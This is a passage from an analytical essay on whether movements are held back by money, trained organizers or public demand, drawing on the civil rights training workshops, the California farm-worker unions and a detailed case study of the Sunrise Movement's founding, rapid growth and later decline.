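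A few trained activists seem to have made a large difference when they joined struggling campaigns, as the organizer explanation would predict. But Isaac and colleagues relied on histories and interviews with participants, and they picked Nashville as an outstanding example. According to Vanderbilt University's *Learning from the Nashville model of social change* (2021), the SCLC and its allies chose the city as an ideal training site because its segregation was "soft" and it was central to the South. Easier conditions may therefore explain some of the local success that followed the workshops. Unlike a history of one city, statistical studies of the 1960 sit-ins can compare many cities.

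Activists also learned outside workshops. *Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation* (2016), a study of participants in the early Nashville movement, found that both workshop training and earlier experience of nonviolent protest helped explain how intensely and persistently people participated. Activists who had already protested elsewhere might therefore need a training school less. Because the study covered only people who had joined, it can't show whether the workshops brought in anyone who would otherwise have stayed away.

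Much of the civil rights training also taught people to handle violence that most campaigns don't face. Waging Nonviolence's *In times of rapid change victory comes to those who train* (2020), by a trainer from the 1964 Mississippi Freedom Summer, explains that SNCC used role-playing to prepare activists for attacks by white supremacists. Such training is vital in some places, but it doesn't help a group recruit its first hundred members in a city where nobody attacks protesters.

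### Public demand

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that protest "wells up" when the institutions that govern people's lives change dramatically, and that organizers and leaders don't create it. The book covers the unemployed workers' movement of the early Depression, the industrial strikes later in the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement.

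Truthout's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?*, an essay by Mark and Paul Engler, explains why Piven and Cloward also thought that building organizations weakens protest. During a surge, organizers try to turn it into a permanent organization, expecting that organization to grow and become powerful. Its leaders then have to protect it, so they avoid risks. They also overestimate what they can win through the access they gain to some officials. In the 1930s, Piven and Cloward wrote, strikes spread mostly despite existing unions, and nearly all union leaders worked to limit them.

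If this is right, protest should rise and fall with social conditions whether or not a place has organizers, and a surge may even end sooner where organizers are busiest signing up members. Training people to build organizations could then make a movement smaller.

Piven and Cloward did see a use for another kind of skill, though. They defended King's SCLC against the complaint that it moved from city to city without building local groups, arguing that its purpose was to create crises the federal government would have to deal with. They also advised organizers to act as if protest were always possible, because sometimes it would be. The Englers emphasize these passages, which suit a method that trains people to set off protests. Piven and Cloward later founded Human SERVE, an organization that was instrumental in passing the 1993 law that lets Americans register to vote when they get a driver's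 license.

The movements in the book arose among people with urgent problems such as unemployment. Advanced AI has not caused most people problems of this kind. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a member of the protest research group Social Change Lab, lists five things a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. It finds problems with AI on all five but puts grievances first, because people were then "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". It also says that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist. A group that waits for public alarm before organizing could therefore miss its chance.

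Demand is hard to measure. Polls count what McCarthy and Zald called adherents, and most adherents of any cause never do anything for it. The demand that matters to a movement is the number of people who would give up an evening if someone competent asked them. Majority support for a policy in a poll could accompany weak demand of this kind, or strong demand that nobody has organized.

### The farm-worker unions

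Marshall Ganz compared three organizations that tried to unionize California's farm workers in the same years, and concluded that resourcefulness can make up for a lack of resources (*Resources and Resourcefulness*, 2000). *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009) gives a longer account.

The AFL-CIO began organizing farm workers in the late 1950s through its Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee. The Teamsters, then the country's largest union, followed two years later. They already represented 50,000 workers in California's canneries and packinghouses. In 1962 Cesar Chavez started the National Farm Workers Association without the backing of a large union. Time reported that 287 people came to its first meeting and that it had 1,000 members by August 1964, with dues of $3.50 a month. If every member paid, that came to $42,000 a year.

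In 1965 Filipino grape workers persuaded the AFL-CIO committee to authorize a strike of 800 people. A week later Chavez's association brought out 2,000 Mexican workers and began to run the strike like a civil rights campaign, with civil disobedience, boycotts, and help from churches and students. In the spring of 1966 about 50 strikers walked 300 miles to Sacramento. Schenley Industries, a liquor distributor that grew grapes, was being boycotted and didn't want the march to end in a national rally against it, so it recognized the association while the marchers were still on the road. When they reached the capitol, 10,000 people met them. The association later absorbed the AFL-CIO committee to become the United Farm Workers, drove the Teamsters from the fields, and had the whole table grape industry under contract by July 1970.

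Ganz attributes this to "strategic capacity", the ability to devise good strategy. It combines how motivated the leaders are, how much relevant knowledge they can draw on, and how well they learn from what happens. Chavez's team knew farm workers, churches, students and unions, while its rivals mostly knew unions. The team also held regular, open discussions in which members could disagree and then decide.

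The source of the money also matters in this theory, because an organization that lives on members' dues has to do things its members want, while one that lives on outside grants can keep making the same mistakes as long as the grants continue. CSUN's *Towards a Social Movement, Fall 1965* similarly treats the association's lack of a national sponsor as an advantage, because its leaders had to work out for themselves what to do next.

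The comparison is a good test because the three organizations faced the same growers, the same law on consumer boycotts and the same public mood, so public sympathy for farm workers can't explain why the poorest one won. Ganz points out that the other two could also have organized consumer boycotts, and had more members in the cities where shops sold the grapes.

This case is weaker evidence for training, because the losing committee also had experienced organizers. Cabrillo College's *Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee (AWOC)* describes the committee's leaders as veterans of trade unions and farm-worker organizing, and says it gained 12,000 members in its first two years, twelve times as many as Chavez had after a similar period. According to Cabrillo College's *AWOC Organizing*, the AFL-CIO's president declared the effort a failure in July 1961 and withdrew its charter and money.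 So the better-funded committee had unreliable funding, and its fast early growth is some evidence that money helps.

The winners had learned from a skilled teacher. According to Marshall Ganz's website, Chavez and Dolores Huerta, another of the union's leaders, had worked for the organizer Fred Ross at the Community Service Organization. Ross later joined them, and his careful record of each worker who supported the union helped it beat the Teamsters at the DiGiorgio corporation in 1966. This supports the view that good organizers matter, but these organizers became good through long apprenticeship in paid jobs, so their success is weak evidence of what a three-day course can do.

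Money and demand also played a part in the victory. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Viva la Causa* describes the many hours staff and volunteers spent raising funds, and Chavez urging Huerta not to be shy about asking poor people for dues. Farm workers were already restless and had staged a wave of strikes between 1959 and 1962. Chavez was a step or two behind them, according to a libcom *Book review* of Frank Bardacke's history of the union. Earlier unions had failed at least partly because growers could bring in new immigrant workers, and the bracero program, which supplied workers from Mexico, ended in 1965. These changes help explain why a union could succeed in the 1960s, but not why Chavez's union was the one that did.

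Ganz also has a stake in the account, since he joined the union in 1965 and worked for it for 16 years. He says he didn't test the effect of any single variable, and he assessed each group's strategic capacity knowing which had won. This risks circular reasoning, in which the winners must have had strategic capacity because they won. He partly avoids it by tying the concept to things an observer could check in advance, such as whom the leaders know, how they make decisions and who pays them. But Climate Advocacy Lab (2026) also includes operational flexibility and coalition work in the term, and the more it covers, the easier it is to find in any group that succeeds.

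The union's decline in the 1980s and 1990s is a second test of a kind. Ganz argues that an organization can lose strategic capacity even while its resources grow. Wells and Villarejo (2004) likewise found that the farm workers' own strategic choices sometimes did more than the political climate to weaken their position, although Ganz was among those who helped with their research.

A well-funded campaign can also fail when much of the public is sympathetic. *Civic Feedbacks*, a political science article, contrasts the farm workers with a legislative campaign that lost despite rich business allies and a large advertising budget. It concludes that existing theory overestimates groups with resources and underestimates groups without them. Together these cases are good evidence that money is not enough, but they don't show that a training institute could supply what was missing.

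### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Money, trained organizers and public demand affect one another. Training costs money, and skilled organizers raise money. A popular cause attracts donors and talented people, so the three tend to occur together.

Saavedra and Engler complained that donors undervalued training. If they are right, some movements lack organizers because funders choose not to pay for enough training, and more money would help only if funders spent more of it there. Donors have an understandable reason to prefer campaign groups, which can point to their own protests and victories. The results of a training appear years later in other groups' work, where it is hard to tell how much the training contributed. But Saavedra and Engler ran a training institute that needed donations, so they had a reason to think training deserved more money.

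The limit can also move. Suppose a city group pays $70,000 a year for each organizer, and each organizer can keep 50 people active. The group has $210,000, enough for three organizers, but can find only two trained ones. 400 people in the city would take part if someone competent asked them. The shortage of trained organizers limits the group to 100 active people. If it found a third, it could reach 150, and money would become the limit.

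| What changes | Organizers the budget covers | Trained organizers available | People willing | People active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 400 | 100 |
| Budget doubles | 6 | 2 | 400 | 100 |
| Two more people train | 3 | 4 | 400 | 150 |
| Both of these | 6 | 4 | 400 | 200 |
| Twice as many are willing | 3 | 2 | 800 | 100 |
| Only 60 are willing, with double the budget and two more trained | 6 | 4 | 60 | 60 |

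Doubling the group's budget achieves nothing at first, so a funder might conclude that money doesn't matter. Once two more people have trained, the original budget can pay only one of them, and the extra money becomes useful. Someone who studied the group a year later could reasonably conclude that money was the problem all along.

Real groups are more flexible than in this example. Volunteers ran IfNotNow's trainings, so a group can have many organizers and little money. A successful protest can also increase the number of people willing to join, which is fixed in the example.

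The most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which a group splits a list of sympathizers at random between trained and untrained recruiters, then counts how many come to a meeting and how many return. If the trained recruiters bring in several times as many people, the group is probably held back by a lack of trained organizers. If hardly anyone comes for either, demand for that group's activities is probably weak. If plenty of people come but the group has no staff time or room for a second meeting, it needs money.

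## How training led to the launch of the Sunrise Movement

Sunrise's founders got money, training and public attention at different times, which makes it easier to see what each contributed, even without an experiment. One founder had a small grant in 2013. Several began training with Momentum in 2014 and 2015, and most Americans had never heard of the group until November 2018.

### The US Climate Plan

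In the summer of 2013, Evan Weber and Matthew Lichtash, students from Wesleyan University in Connecticut, and Michael Dorsey, a visiting professor there, used a $30,000 grant to write a national climate plan. The Sierra Club, a large environmental organization, let them work in its Washington office, according to *Inside the Sunrise Movement (it didn’t happen by accident)* (Matthews, Bowlin and Hulac, 2018). After two months they had about 35 pages, which relied heavily on carbon taxes and also proposed ending fossil fuel leases on federal land. To promote the plan, they set up a group called the US Climate Plan, which they incorporated in January 2014.

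The plan didn't attract a movement. Lichtash went to work for New York's public power authority, and Weber waited tables and made deliveries by bicycle while he looked for support. The plan's failure is only weak evidence against the view that a lack of money holds movements back, because the grant paid for writing and left little for organizing.

Weber had taken part in Occupy Wall Street in 2011 and believed climate campaigners would need something like it, but with a clearer idea of what to do once they had people's attention. He had reached one of Momentum's main lessons on his own. He also met other activists during this time, including students in the divestment campaigns. At a climate march in New York in 2014 he met Dyanna Jaye, who later co-founded Sunrise with him.

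### The divestment campaigns

Several other founders learned to organize by pressing universities to sell their fossil fuel holdings. Sara Blazevic led a 33-day sit-in at Swarthmore College in 2015. Varshini Prakash led a sit-in at the University of Massachusetts in 2016. Police arrested 34 people there, and the campaign won. Both women worked with the Fossil Fuel Divestment Student Network, which William Lawrence, another Sunrise founder, had helped start.

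Some had experience off campus too. *Varshini Prakash of the Sunrise Movement on Climate Justice*, an interview in The Nation, describes Prakash rousing several hundred people before a march to the White House in March 2014. Police arrested nearly 400 of the marchers. At the 2015 climate summit in Paris, United Nations rules banned some kinds of visual protest, so Jaye and her peers painted zeros around their eyes to call for zero emissions by 2050. Hundreds of young people walked around the talks with these painted zeros.

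The founders could therefore lead an occupation, speak to a crowd and attract reporters before Sunrise existed. They also knew one another and many other young people worried about the climate. But they didn't think their campaigns could grow large enough. Prakash told Waging Nonviolence in 2017 that they kept asking whether millions of people were taking part, and the answer was clearly no. Campus campaigns also lose members as students graduate, and Prakash hoped Sunrise would be the next step for people leaving those campaigns.

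### Training with Momentum

According to Mother Jones, Prakash and many of the other founders attended Momentum's first trainings in New York in 2014 and 2015. Blazevic and about a dozen others attended one in the summer of 2016. *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2* (Jaye and Lawrence, 2022) says the whole founding team trained with Momentum.

These dates make it hard to separate the effects of the training from those of the Sunrise founders' earlier experience. If Prakash had already attended Momentum when she led the 2016 sit-in, the course may have contributed to her success on campus. The divestment campaigns also influenced Momentum, since one of its founders had come from them.

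Accounts differ on when the planning started. The New Republic's *The Story Behind the Green New Deal's Meteoric Rise* traces it to late 2015, when Blazevic and Prakash gathered friends for meetings in Brooklyn and Philadelphia. Lawrence's *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1* (2022) describes a year of strategic planning by 12 people, starting in early 2016. Matthews and colleagues date the start to nine months before the April 2017 launch, or about July 2016, around the time of that summer's training. The friends probably met informally for some months before they began detailed work.

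Blazevic and several other leaders learned about frontloading at a Momentum training, and their use of it is the clearest link between the course and the way Sunrise began. They waited and planned, although as experienced protesters they could easily have gone straight to a protest.

Momentum also helped beyond the course. Lawrence had been its development director, in charge of fundraising, so at least one founder knew the institute from inside. Lawrence and Jaye write in *Understanding Sunrise* that Momentum "supported us during our formative years", but they don't say whether this meant coaching, design sessions or something else. Momentum certainly trained Sunrise's founders, but it is less certain whether it also incubated the group, because the founders describe the plan as their own work.

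They probably gained as much from the people they met through Momentum. Its trainees eagerly read *Rules for Revolutionaries*, a book by two organizers from Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, for ideas on recruiting and training newcomers. Some also studied how a small, organized faction can change a political party's priorities. That circle included future leaders of Sunrise and of Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing challengers in Democratic primaries. The two groups later worked together on the Green New Deal. A founder who learned the method from a book would not have had these contacts.

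### Planning, and planning again after Trump

Blazevic began with the spring 1963 civil rights protests in Birmingham, Alabama. She asked what it would take to produce a similar surge around a wildfire or a hurricane. According to Sierra Club's *Varshini Prakash Has a Blueprint for Change*, the group also studied the campaign against apartheid.

The founders took from Momentum the idea that protest should make an issue more important to voters and polarize them. They expected most protests to fail at this, but Lawrence writes that even if only one in 20 spread widely online, it would reach large new audiences. Momentum's course described mass protest and structure-based organizing and gave examples of groups that had combined them, but it had no step-by-step plan for building such an organization in the United States.

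The founders' first strategy assumed that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election and that a Democratic president would respond to public pressure. Donald Trump's victory made that strategy useless. Blazevic told Lasoff that their whole theory of popular support had depended on a government that would listen. The founders now aimed for new federal laws in 2021 and decided they had to help win elections first.

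Momentum's early trainings had mostly avoided elections and party politics, so for the electoral part of their plan the founders copied the Sanders campaign's volunteer teams, online phone banks and large conference calls that ended with a request for everyone to do something. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything* helped persuade them to demand large government investment in place of the carbon taxes that Weber had favored in 2013.

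Sunrise first appeared at a climate protest in Washington, where its founders looked for supporters in the crowd. They planned trainings in ten politically important states that summer and fall. Prakash wanted 300 young people to spend six months working on the 2018 midterm elections.

Between 70 and 85 people joined the program, named Sunrise Semester. This was about a quarter of their target, even though Lawrence had searched hundreds of Facebook groups and message boards for recruits and Jaye had traveled the country meeting local groups. The recruits lived on small stipends in eight shared houses across five swing states. They knocked on doors, registered voters, and challenged politicians who took money from fossil fuel companies. Lawrence and Jaye say the idea of shared housing was common around Momentum and came from Catholic Worker communities, the civil rights movement, and Cesar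 Chavez's farm-worker union.

Other experiments in these two years failed. Sunrise gave talks in schools and had people make "Climate Legacy Time Capsules", which Jaye and Lawrence thought were more trouble than they were worth. Confronting politicians in person while someone filmed it did work, and it took only a few people and almost no training. In 2018 an 18-year-old member of Sunrise Semester, Rose Strauss, publicly challenged Scott Wagner, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, who had blamed climate change partly on human body heat. The exchange got Strauss into The New York Times.

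By the fall of 2018 Sunrise had about 16 full-time staff and had raised around $1 million since its founding, including early help from the climate group 350.org. It had 20 to 25 local groups, called hubs, and about 200 active leaders. That was modest for 19 months of work by trained and experienced people.

### The sit-in

Weber and the others knew that party leaders set their priorities in the weeks after an election, so they decided to protest in Washington before any other group was ready. On November 13, 2018, a week after Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, about 200 activists went to the office of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader. Most had taken part in Sunrise Semester.

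The protesters carried envelopes holding pictures of people and places they feared losing. Some sat along the walls while others stood in the middle and told their stories. A teenager from Northern California described ash falling from the sky for a week. The group then sang old protest songs and new ones of their own, and police arrested 51 people.

Sunrise had asked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won a House seat in New York, to publicize the protest, and she decided to come in person. That day she, Sunrise and Justice Democrats presented a first version of the Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions quickly through public investment and guaranteed jobs. Reporters covered it partly as a quarrel among Democrats. Within three weeks nearly 20 members of the incoming Congress had endorsed the plan, though Pelosi later revived an older climate committee instead of creating the one Sunrise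 had demanded.

### Which parts came from Momentum

Sunrise's singing came from the songwriting module in Momentum's course, but its storytelling has several sources. Momentum used personal stories in its trainings, and one of Sunrise's eleven principles is that members tell their own. Lawrence also credits Marshall Ganz's teaching on public narrative directly, as well as a project that developed messages about race and class. Prakash gives another reason, unrelated to any method. She and the other founders had noticed that climate activists never talked about their grief, so they built ways of doing so into the new group.

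Sunrise's principles and hubs closely follow the idea of movement DNA. Any three members can act in Sunrise's name if they keep to the principles, and they should ask for advice but not permission. Monica Guzman, an organizer in Los Angeles, told Lasoff that her hub's podcast began this way. But the founders only partly accepted Momentum's belief that local groups could run themselves, and they kept a central team to raise money, talk to the press and run national campaigns.

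Sunrise also ran its own mass trainings. A first course taught the group's story and strategy, a second prepared people to lead, and a third taught members to train others. Ina Morton, another Los Angeles organizer, learned from members of her hub who had learned from national trainers, so training spread much as it had in the Serbian group Otpor. Before a 2019 San Francisco protest calling for a presidential debate on climate change, Sunrise trained 200 to 300 people in a day, many of them new to the group.

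Sunrise took its electoral work, phone banks and online steps for starting a hub mainly from other campaigns. Lawrence and Jaye think it combined mass protest with electioneering more than with structure-based organizing. So Momentum supplied much of Sunrise's culture and its idea of how movements grow, but fewer of its practical methods.

### How fast Sunrise grew

The sit-in tested how well Sunrise could absorb newcomers. It held its first conference call for them two days later.

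| Date | Size or activity |
|---|---|
| Before November 13, 2018 | 20 to 25 hubs and about 200 active leaders |
| November 15 | 400 people on the first call |
| About November 20 | 100 to 150 local protests, in dozens of states |
| Early December | More than 100 hubs |
| December 10 | About 1,500 people at a second protest in Washington |
| Late 2019 | 200 hubs and 15,000 members |
| 2021 | Nearly 500 hubs |

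Sunrise started at least 75 hubs in three weeks, three times as many as in the previous 19 months. The Environmental Law Institute's *This Is How the Light Gets In* reports that police arrested close to 150 people at the December protest and that ten more representatives backed the proposed committee.

This is good evidence of fast recruitment but weaker evidence of absorption, which also requires people to get training and stay. Most of the figures come from Sunrise itself, and they count hubs, calls and protests, not how many newcomers finished a training or were still active six months later. The late 2019 figures average 75 members per hub, but a new hub might have had only a handful, and a "member" may have done no more than sign up.

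The Los Angeles hub better shows how newcomers fared. At first, it held a one-on-one meeting with each new person to find them a suitable team. When too many people signed up, it switched to group welcome calls. Its organizers still looked for promising members and brought 50 people to a weekend leadership retreat in January 2020. Morton was asked to plan and lead a protest at a gas field after only a month. Most people given a job that early will learn quickly, but some will do it badly or leave.

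Sunrise was also unusually well prepared for the surge, with more than 70 people who had spent months living together and campaigning. If all 70 could lead trainings, in teams of four with 50 newcomers each, as in the invented example above, they could have trained 850 people in a first round. The 200 activists in Pelosi's office were nearly all of Sunrise's active leaders, so without Sunrise Semester, few people would have been available to organize the local protests a week later.

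Prakash thinks Momentum made the difference here. She told Mother Jones that other groups might have congratulated themselves and gone home, whereas Sunrise asked how to turn the attention into members and leaders. Jaye and Lawrence also credit the techniques they took from online campaigning. Momentum gave them the habit of planning for a surge, and these techniques made it practical to handle one across dozens of states.

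### Would it have happened anyway?

In the 2017 interview, when few people had heard of Sunrise, Prakash said that many of its basic ideas came from Momentum's model and that the founders had improvised from there. She said this before Sunrise had succeeded, so the founders are unlikely to have invented Momentum's influence afterward to make their rise look planned. Lawrence may be biased in Momentum's favor because he had worked for it, but his essays also criticize it at length.

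The training influenced Sunrise's design, but that doesn't prove Sunrise needed it. A new youth climate organization would probably have appeared around 2017 without Momentum, because the founders were already looking for something new and Weber had started a climate group before. It would probably have launched sooner, with less of a plan, and been less ready for a surge of recruits.

Experience alone doesn't explain Sunrise either. Young climate activists had been organizing in the United States since about 2006, and by Lawrence's account none of their groups had made climate a leading national issue. Many of those activists must have been as experienced as Sunrise's founders. But Momentum wasn't the only change by 2016. Sanders's campaign had just shown that millions of young people would support a candidate well to the left of the Democratic leadership, and Sunrise borrowed from it as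 freely as from Momentum.

Trump's election made many people want to act. Prakash said in 2017 that people were "coming out of the woodwork" after the president announced that the country would leave the Paris climate agreement. But Sunrise was still small after nearly two years of his presidency, so public anger was not enough by itself. TIME observed in 2022 that many of the movements that flourished under Trump had since faded. His presidency may have done more for Sunrise indirectly, by forcing the founders into electoral politics and by helping Democrats win the House, which gave Sunrise a party leader to pressure.

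The United Nations climate panel's report of October 2018 warned that the world could pass 1.5°C of warming in as little as 12 years. The sit-in took place about five weeks later, not days later as The Correspondent reports, and Weber attributes its timing to the election calendar. The report probably made reporters and newcomers more receptive, but every other climate group could use it too, so it can't explain why Sunrise was the one that took off.

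The most serious rival explanation is Ocasio-Cortez's involvement. Mother Jones suggested the protest might have been quickly forgotten without her, and Weber said her presence "took it through the roof". She was already famous for defeating a senior Democrat in her primary. Sunrise had given her campaign only light support, and its founders could not have planned for her fame. But Sunrise had endorsed her, and she had backed a pledge to refuse fossil fuel money, which Sunrise was promoting. Lawrence and Jaye believe Sunrise Semester's election work gave the group the credibility to form the alliance.

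Later growth has still more possible causes, including Greta Thunberg's school strikes, which spread around the world during 2019, and more fires and floods. The first three weeks after the sit-in are therefore the best period for judging absorption.

Over Sunrise's first two years, its founders' training changed little, but the number of people paying attention grew enormously. The movement grew slowly before the sit-in and very fast after it. A training institute's graduates can evidently remain a small group until something draws the public in, as the method predicts. Sunrise's organizers were already trained when the public rushed in, so there is no way to tell from its history how many of those hubs would have formed without the training.

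Sunrise's success alone doesn't show how often the training works. The New Republic points out that Cosecha and the Jewish group IfNotNow also drew on Momentum's teaching but did not catch the public's imagination to the same degree. It argues that Sunrise was better at drama and storytelling, with sympathetic young people confronting a clear enemy. That may be right, although it is always possible to find something distinctive about a group after it becomes famous. Cosecha and IfNotNow also worked on issues where a surge of interest might have been harder to start.

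## What Sunrise organizers later said was wrong with the method

In 2019, when Sunrise was growing fast, its leaders told Mother Jones that Momentum's method was their "secret sauce" for keeping a movement from fizzling out. By 2022 some hubs had dissolved, and two of the founders, William Lawrence and Dyanna Jaye, who had both resigned from the leadership in 2021, were publicly explaining why the growth hadn't lasted. Lawrence wrote the first of their *Understanding Sunrise* essays, on strategy, alone. The two then wrote together about organizing methods and how Sunrise governed itself.

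### The founders' argument

Lawrence doesn't regard Sunrise as a failure. In 2018, he writes, moderate Democrats didn't seem to think of climate as a top issue, and by 2020 it was among the top three for most of the party's congressional candidates. He credits the founders' theories with much of this change and blames them for much of what went wrong later.

One theory was that a movement's central demand should be ambiguous, so that people with different hopes can share it. The idea came mainly from the organizer Jonathan Smucker, but it suited Momentum's trainees, who preferred to build support first and argue about policy later. Lawrence thinks the ambiguity worked well for the Green New Deal, which many groups took up and defined for themselves. But it also prevented conflict inside Sunrise. After Biden beat Sanders for the 2020 nomination, members had to decide what to fight for, such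 as a rebuilt welfare state or public ownership, which they couldn't do without exposing their differences.

Lawrence also thinks Sunrise underestimated how much it depended on enthusiasm for Sanders. When Sanders lost, many young leftists stopped campaigning. Momentum's early trainings had avoided elections, so this mistake came from Sunrise's founders rather than from the training.

In the second essay, Jaye and Lawrence make the main complaint against Momentum, which is that it promised a hybrid of mass protest and structure-based organizing but never properly taught the structure-based half. Engler and Saavedra had the experience to teach it, but the course didn't cover it in detail, and few early trainees had worked for unions or community groups. Some trainees reduced the method to "Act, Recruit, Train", a loop in which each protest leads only to the next. Jaye and Lawrence contrast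 this with the approach of the union organizer Jane McAlevey, who taught people to work out who holds power, find the workers others already follow, and run "structure tests", small collective actions that show how many people will actually take part.

The Sunrise organizers' account of the cycle leaves out the quiet preparation phase described in Momentum's participant guide. But in the guide, that phase is mostly for training recruits for the next protest, so it doesn't fill the gap the organizers describe.

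The essays also contain evidence that Momentum was only partly responsible. At a meeting in August 2019, Jaye, Lawrence and their colleagues considered a wave of local Green New Deal campaigns, which might have built longer-lasting hubs. After some agonizing, they stayed with the federal campaign. The training may have made that choice feel natural, but they knew the alternative and rejected it while Sunrise was still growing. Jaye and Lawrence now say that if they could go back to 2019, they would invest more in local organizing.

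### Who ran Sunrise

Sunrise's founders kept a central team despite Momentum's advice but said little about it. Trainers correctly told new members that hubs were fully autonomous, but didn't mention the steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, who directed the national work. Lawrence and Jaye call this "a lie of omission". They had expected left-wing activists to object to a hierarchy.

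The Princeton Progressive's *What Went Wrong with the Sunrise Movement?* is a December 2023 account by a former volunteer from Michigan who joined at 14. A friend of his led protests in California until national staff decided the protests were important enough to take over. Other hubs complained that staff ignored them.

Momentum's defenders can fairly answer that Sunrise had departed from its advice. Under the original design there would have been no national staff to resent, but there might also have been no mass phone banks or coordinated days of action, which helped make Sunrise more than a set of local clubs. Fortune credited the hubs in 2021 with keeping Sunrise nimble on local issues. That can also be true, since a hub could run its own campaign and still have no say in the national one.

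### Members without a vote

The complaint about democracy applies more directly to Momentum. Frontloading is reasonable for a movement's first year, but it gives later members no way to revise the strategy when circumstances change.

Sunrise had a National Hub Council of 15 volunteers to advise its staff. When staff proposed extra support for fifty of the stronger hubs, the council objected that this would help only a tenth of all hubs, and the staff went ahead without changes. In the spring of 2021 other volunteers started the Movement Democracy Project, and some hubs discussed leaving the national organization. Lawrence and Jaye admit that leaders responded by creating committees and subcommittees but refused any proposal that would reduce their own authority.

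The leaders feared that sharing power would cause chaos when a federal climate law was within reach. Congress passed that law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. Lawrence and Jaye call the law Sunrise's biggest legislative victory and describe the decline in its membership as its biggest loss. A more democratic Sunrise might have done no worse in Congress, since by late 2021 the bill depended largely on two senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema.

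The former volunteer supported the reformers, but he writes that some of them also hurt their own case by attacking individual staff members on calls, which confirmed the staff's low opinion of them. When members finally voted on new bylaws in July 2022, about 700 took part, in a movement that he says once had a "universe of 80,000 people". Perhaps most members cared little about governance, or those who cared had already left.

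### Turnover

Sunrise had nearly 500 hubs in 2021. According to Common Dreams, it had more than 400 in December 2022, but a year later the former volunteer estimated about 100. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported 118 in September 2024. Sunrise probably didn't lose 300 hubs in a single year, so the 2022 figure may well have included many that no longer met.

Graduation could explain about three-quarters of the loss of hubs, but only if hubs never found successors to their founders and no new hubs opened. Under those conditions, if a quarter of hubs closed each year as their founders finished four-year degrees, 500 hubs would fall to about 210 after three years. But students had also been graduating while Sunrise was growing.

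The former volunteer calls it dishonest to cite student turnover as a significant reason, although he lists it among the causes elsewhere in the same article. He thinks Sunrise lost its most skilled organizers by ignoring them. His own high school hub survived because he had spent three years preparing a younger student to take over. Preparing a successor is ordinary structure-based organizing, so the case supports Jaye and Lawrence's argument.

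Aru Shiney-Ajay, who ran Sunrise's trainings before becoming its executive director, gave the Los Angeles Times another reason. She said that if a group only ever demands the boldest thing, its members feel they have never won anything, and they leave. This resembles Bill Moyer's "perception of failure", a slump that the Englers treat as normal and want recruits warned about. But Jaye and Lawrence noticed that the longer members stayed, the more repetitive they found the protests and campaigns, and a warning may not help with that.

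### Race and class

Sunrise's shared houses, which continued through two more residential programs in 2019, caused some of the conflict over class. Lawrence and Jaye say the houses turned inexperienced people into reliable leaders. But the low pay was hard on anyone without family money, even with extra help such as a student debt fund. The pay became harder to defend as Sunrise's salaried staff grew from about a dozen in 2018 to more than 50 in 2019 and more than 100 in 2020. Some salaried staff did much the same work as people living on stipends. By the last program, Lawrence and Jaye write, participants felt like an "exploited workforce", and Sunrise closed the houses.

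The conflict over race was partly about messaging. National staff, most of them white, gave hubs a message that felt focus-grouped. Members of color felt they had too little help finding words that would work in their own communities. Many hubs also struggled to recruit beyond a small group of mostly white, college-educated activists.

Mass protest makes this problem likely, because a group that recruits whoever responds to a protest will tend to attract people like its existing members. A union organizer, by contrast, has to win over whoever works in the building. The founders had hoped that knocking on doors in working-class neighborhoods would solve this, but most of them had little experience organizing there.

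Sunrise's defenders can point to the programs it then created for Latino activists and students at historically Black colleges, which helped diversify its national leadership. Ellfeldt (2020) already treated the change as real in *More than warming. How a climate group became diverse*. Momentum's method doesn't require a white, middle-class membership, since the immigrant rights group Cosecha also came out of Momentum.

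Arguments about race also became part of the fight over democracy. The former volunteer says staff dismissed proposals by accusing white volunteers of "centering themselves". When he and about ten others offered to design the new system of delegates in 2022, staff replied that the group couldn't represent the membership's race, class and geography. That was a reasonable objection to a self-selected group, but the staff hadn't been elected by the members either.

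### When the surge ended

Sunrise's leaders informally called their plan for 2020 the "Mass Youth Uprising". Members would hold disruptive climate strikes on Earth Day in April, turn out young voters in November, and then stage the largest student strike yet to pressure the new government. In March, Sanders's hopes collapsed and the pandemic ended large gatherings. Jaye and Lawrence write that Sunrise, which "got its edge from always having a plan", no longer had one.

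Jaye and Lawrence still think the plan would have led to something good without the pandemic, which no training could have helped them foresee. But people could still protest. Ellfeldt's article describes masked Sunrise activists leading a demonstration over police funding outside a Washington lawmaker's home that summer. A method built around trigger events should have helped Sunrise adapt to an opportunity like that, but Jaye and Lawrence say Sunrise never again found a unified federal campaign.

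The Englers' broader answer is that a mass protest group shouldn't have to do everything, because other kinds of organization can preserve its gains. Sunrise tried a version of this in 2019, when it asked unions and other left-wing groups to help work out policy details. Lawrence calls the results mixed. Even if this division of labor works, the protest group's own volunteers still need something worthwhile to do between surges.

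One Sunrise organizer still defends the method's central idea. In *How to grow a movement in the millions*, Powell (2024) puts "Momentum + absorption" first among the ingredients of a mass movement. Her third ingredient is rigor and craft in organizing, which is much of what Jaye and Lawrence found missing. Powell admits that her list comes from experience, not systematic study.

### How far to trust these accounts

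Lawrence and Jaye's account is most believable where it embarrasses them. They had no reason to invent a steering committee that they had kept quiet about, or a meeting at which they rejected the option they now prefer. Insiders can also describe how something went wrong, such as how stipends led to resentment once salaries appeared, which you couldn't learn by counting hubs.

The organizers are less reliable on what would have happened with a different method. Local hubs with deeper roots might have survived 2020, as they believe, but door-knocking and weekly meetings are hard to do in a pandemic. Hindsight also affects their accounts. Lasoff, writing in 2020 after Sunrise's rapid growth, presented it as a real hybrid of protest and structure, and two years later Jaye and Lawrence denied that it had ever been one. Sunrise's fortunes had changed by then, though the training its founders had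 received was the same.

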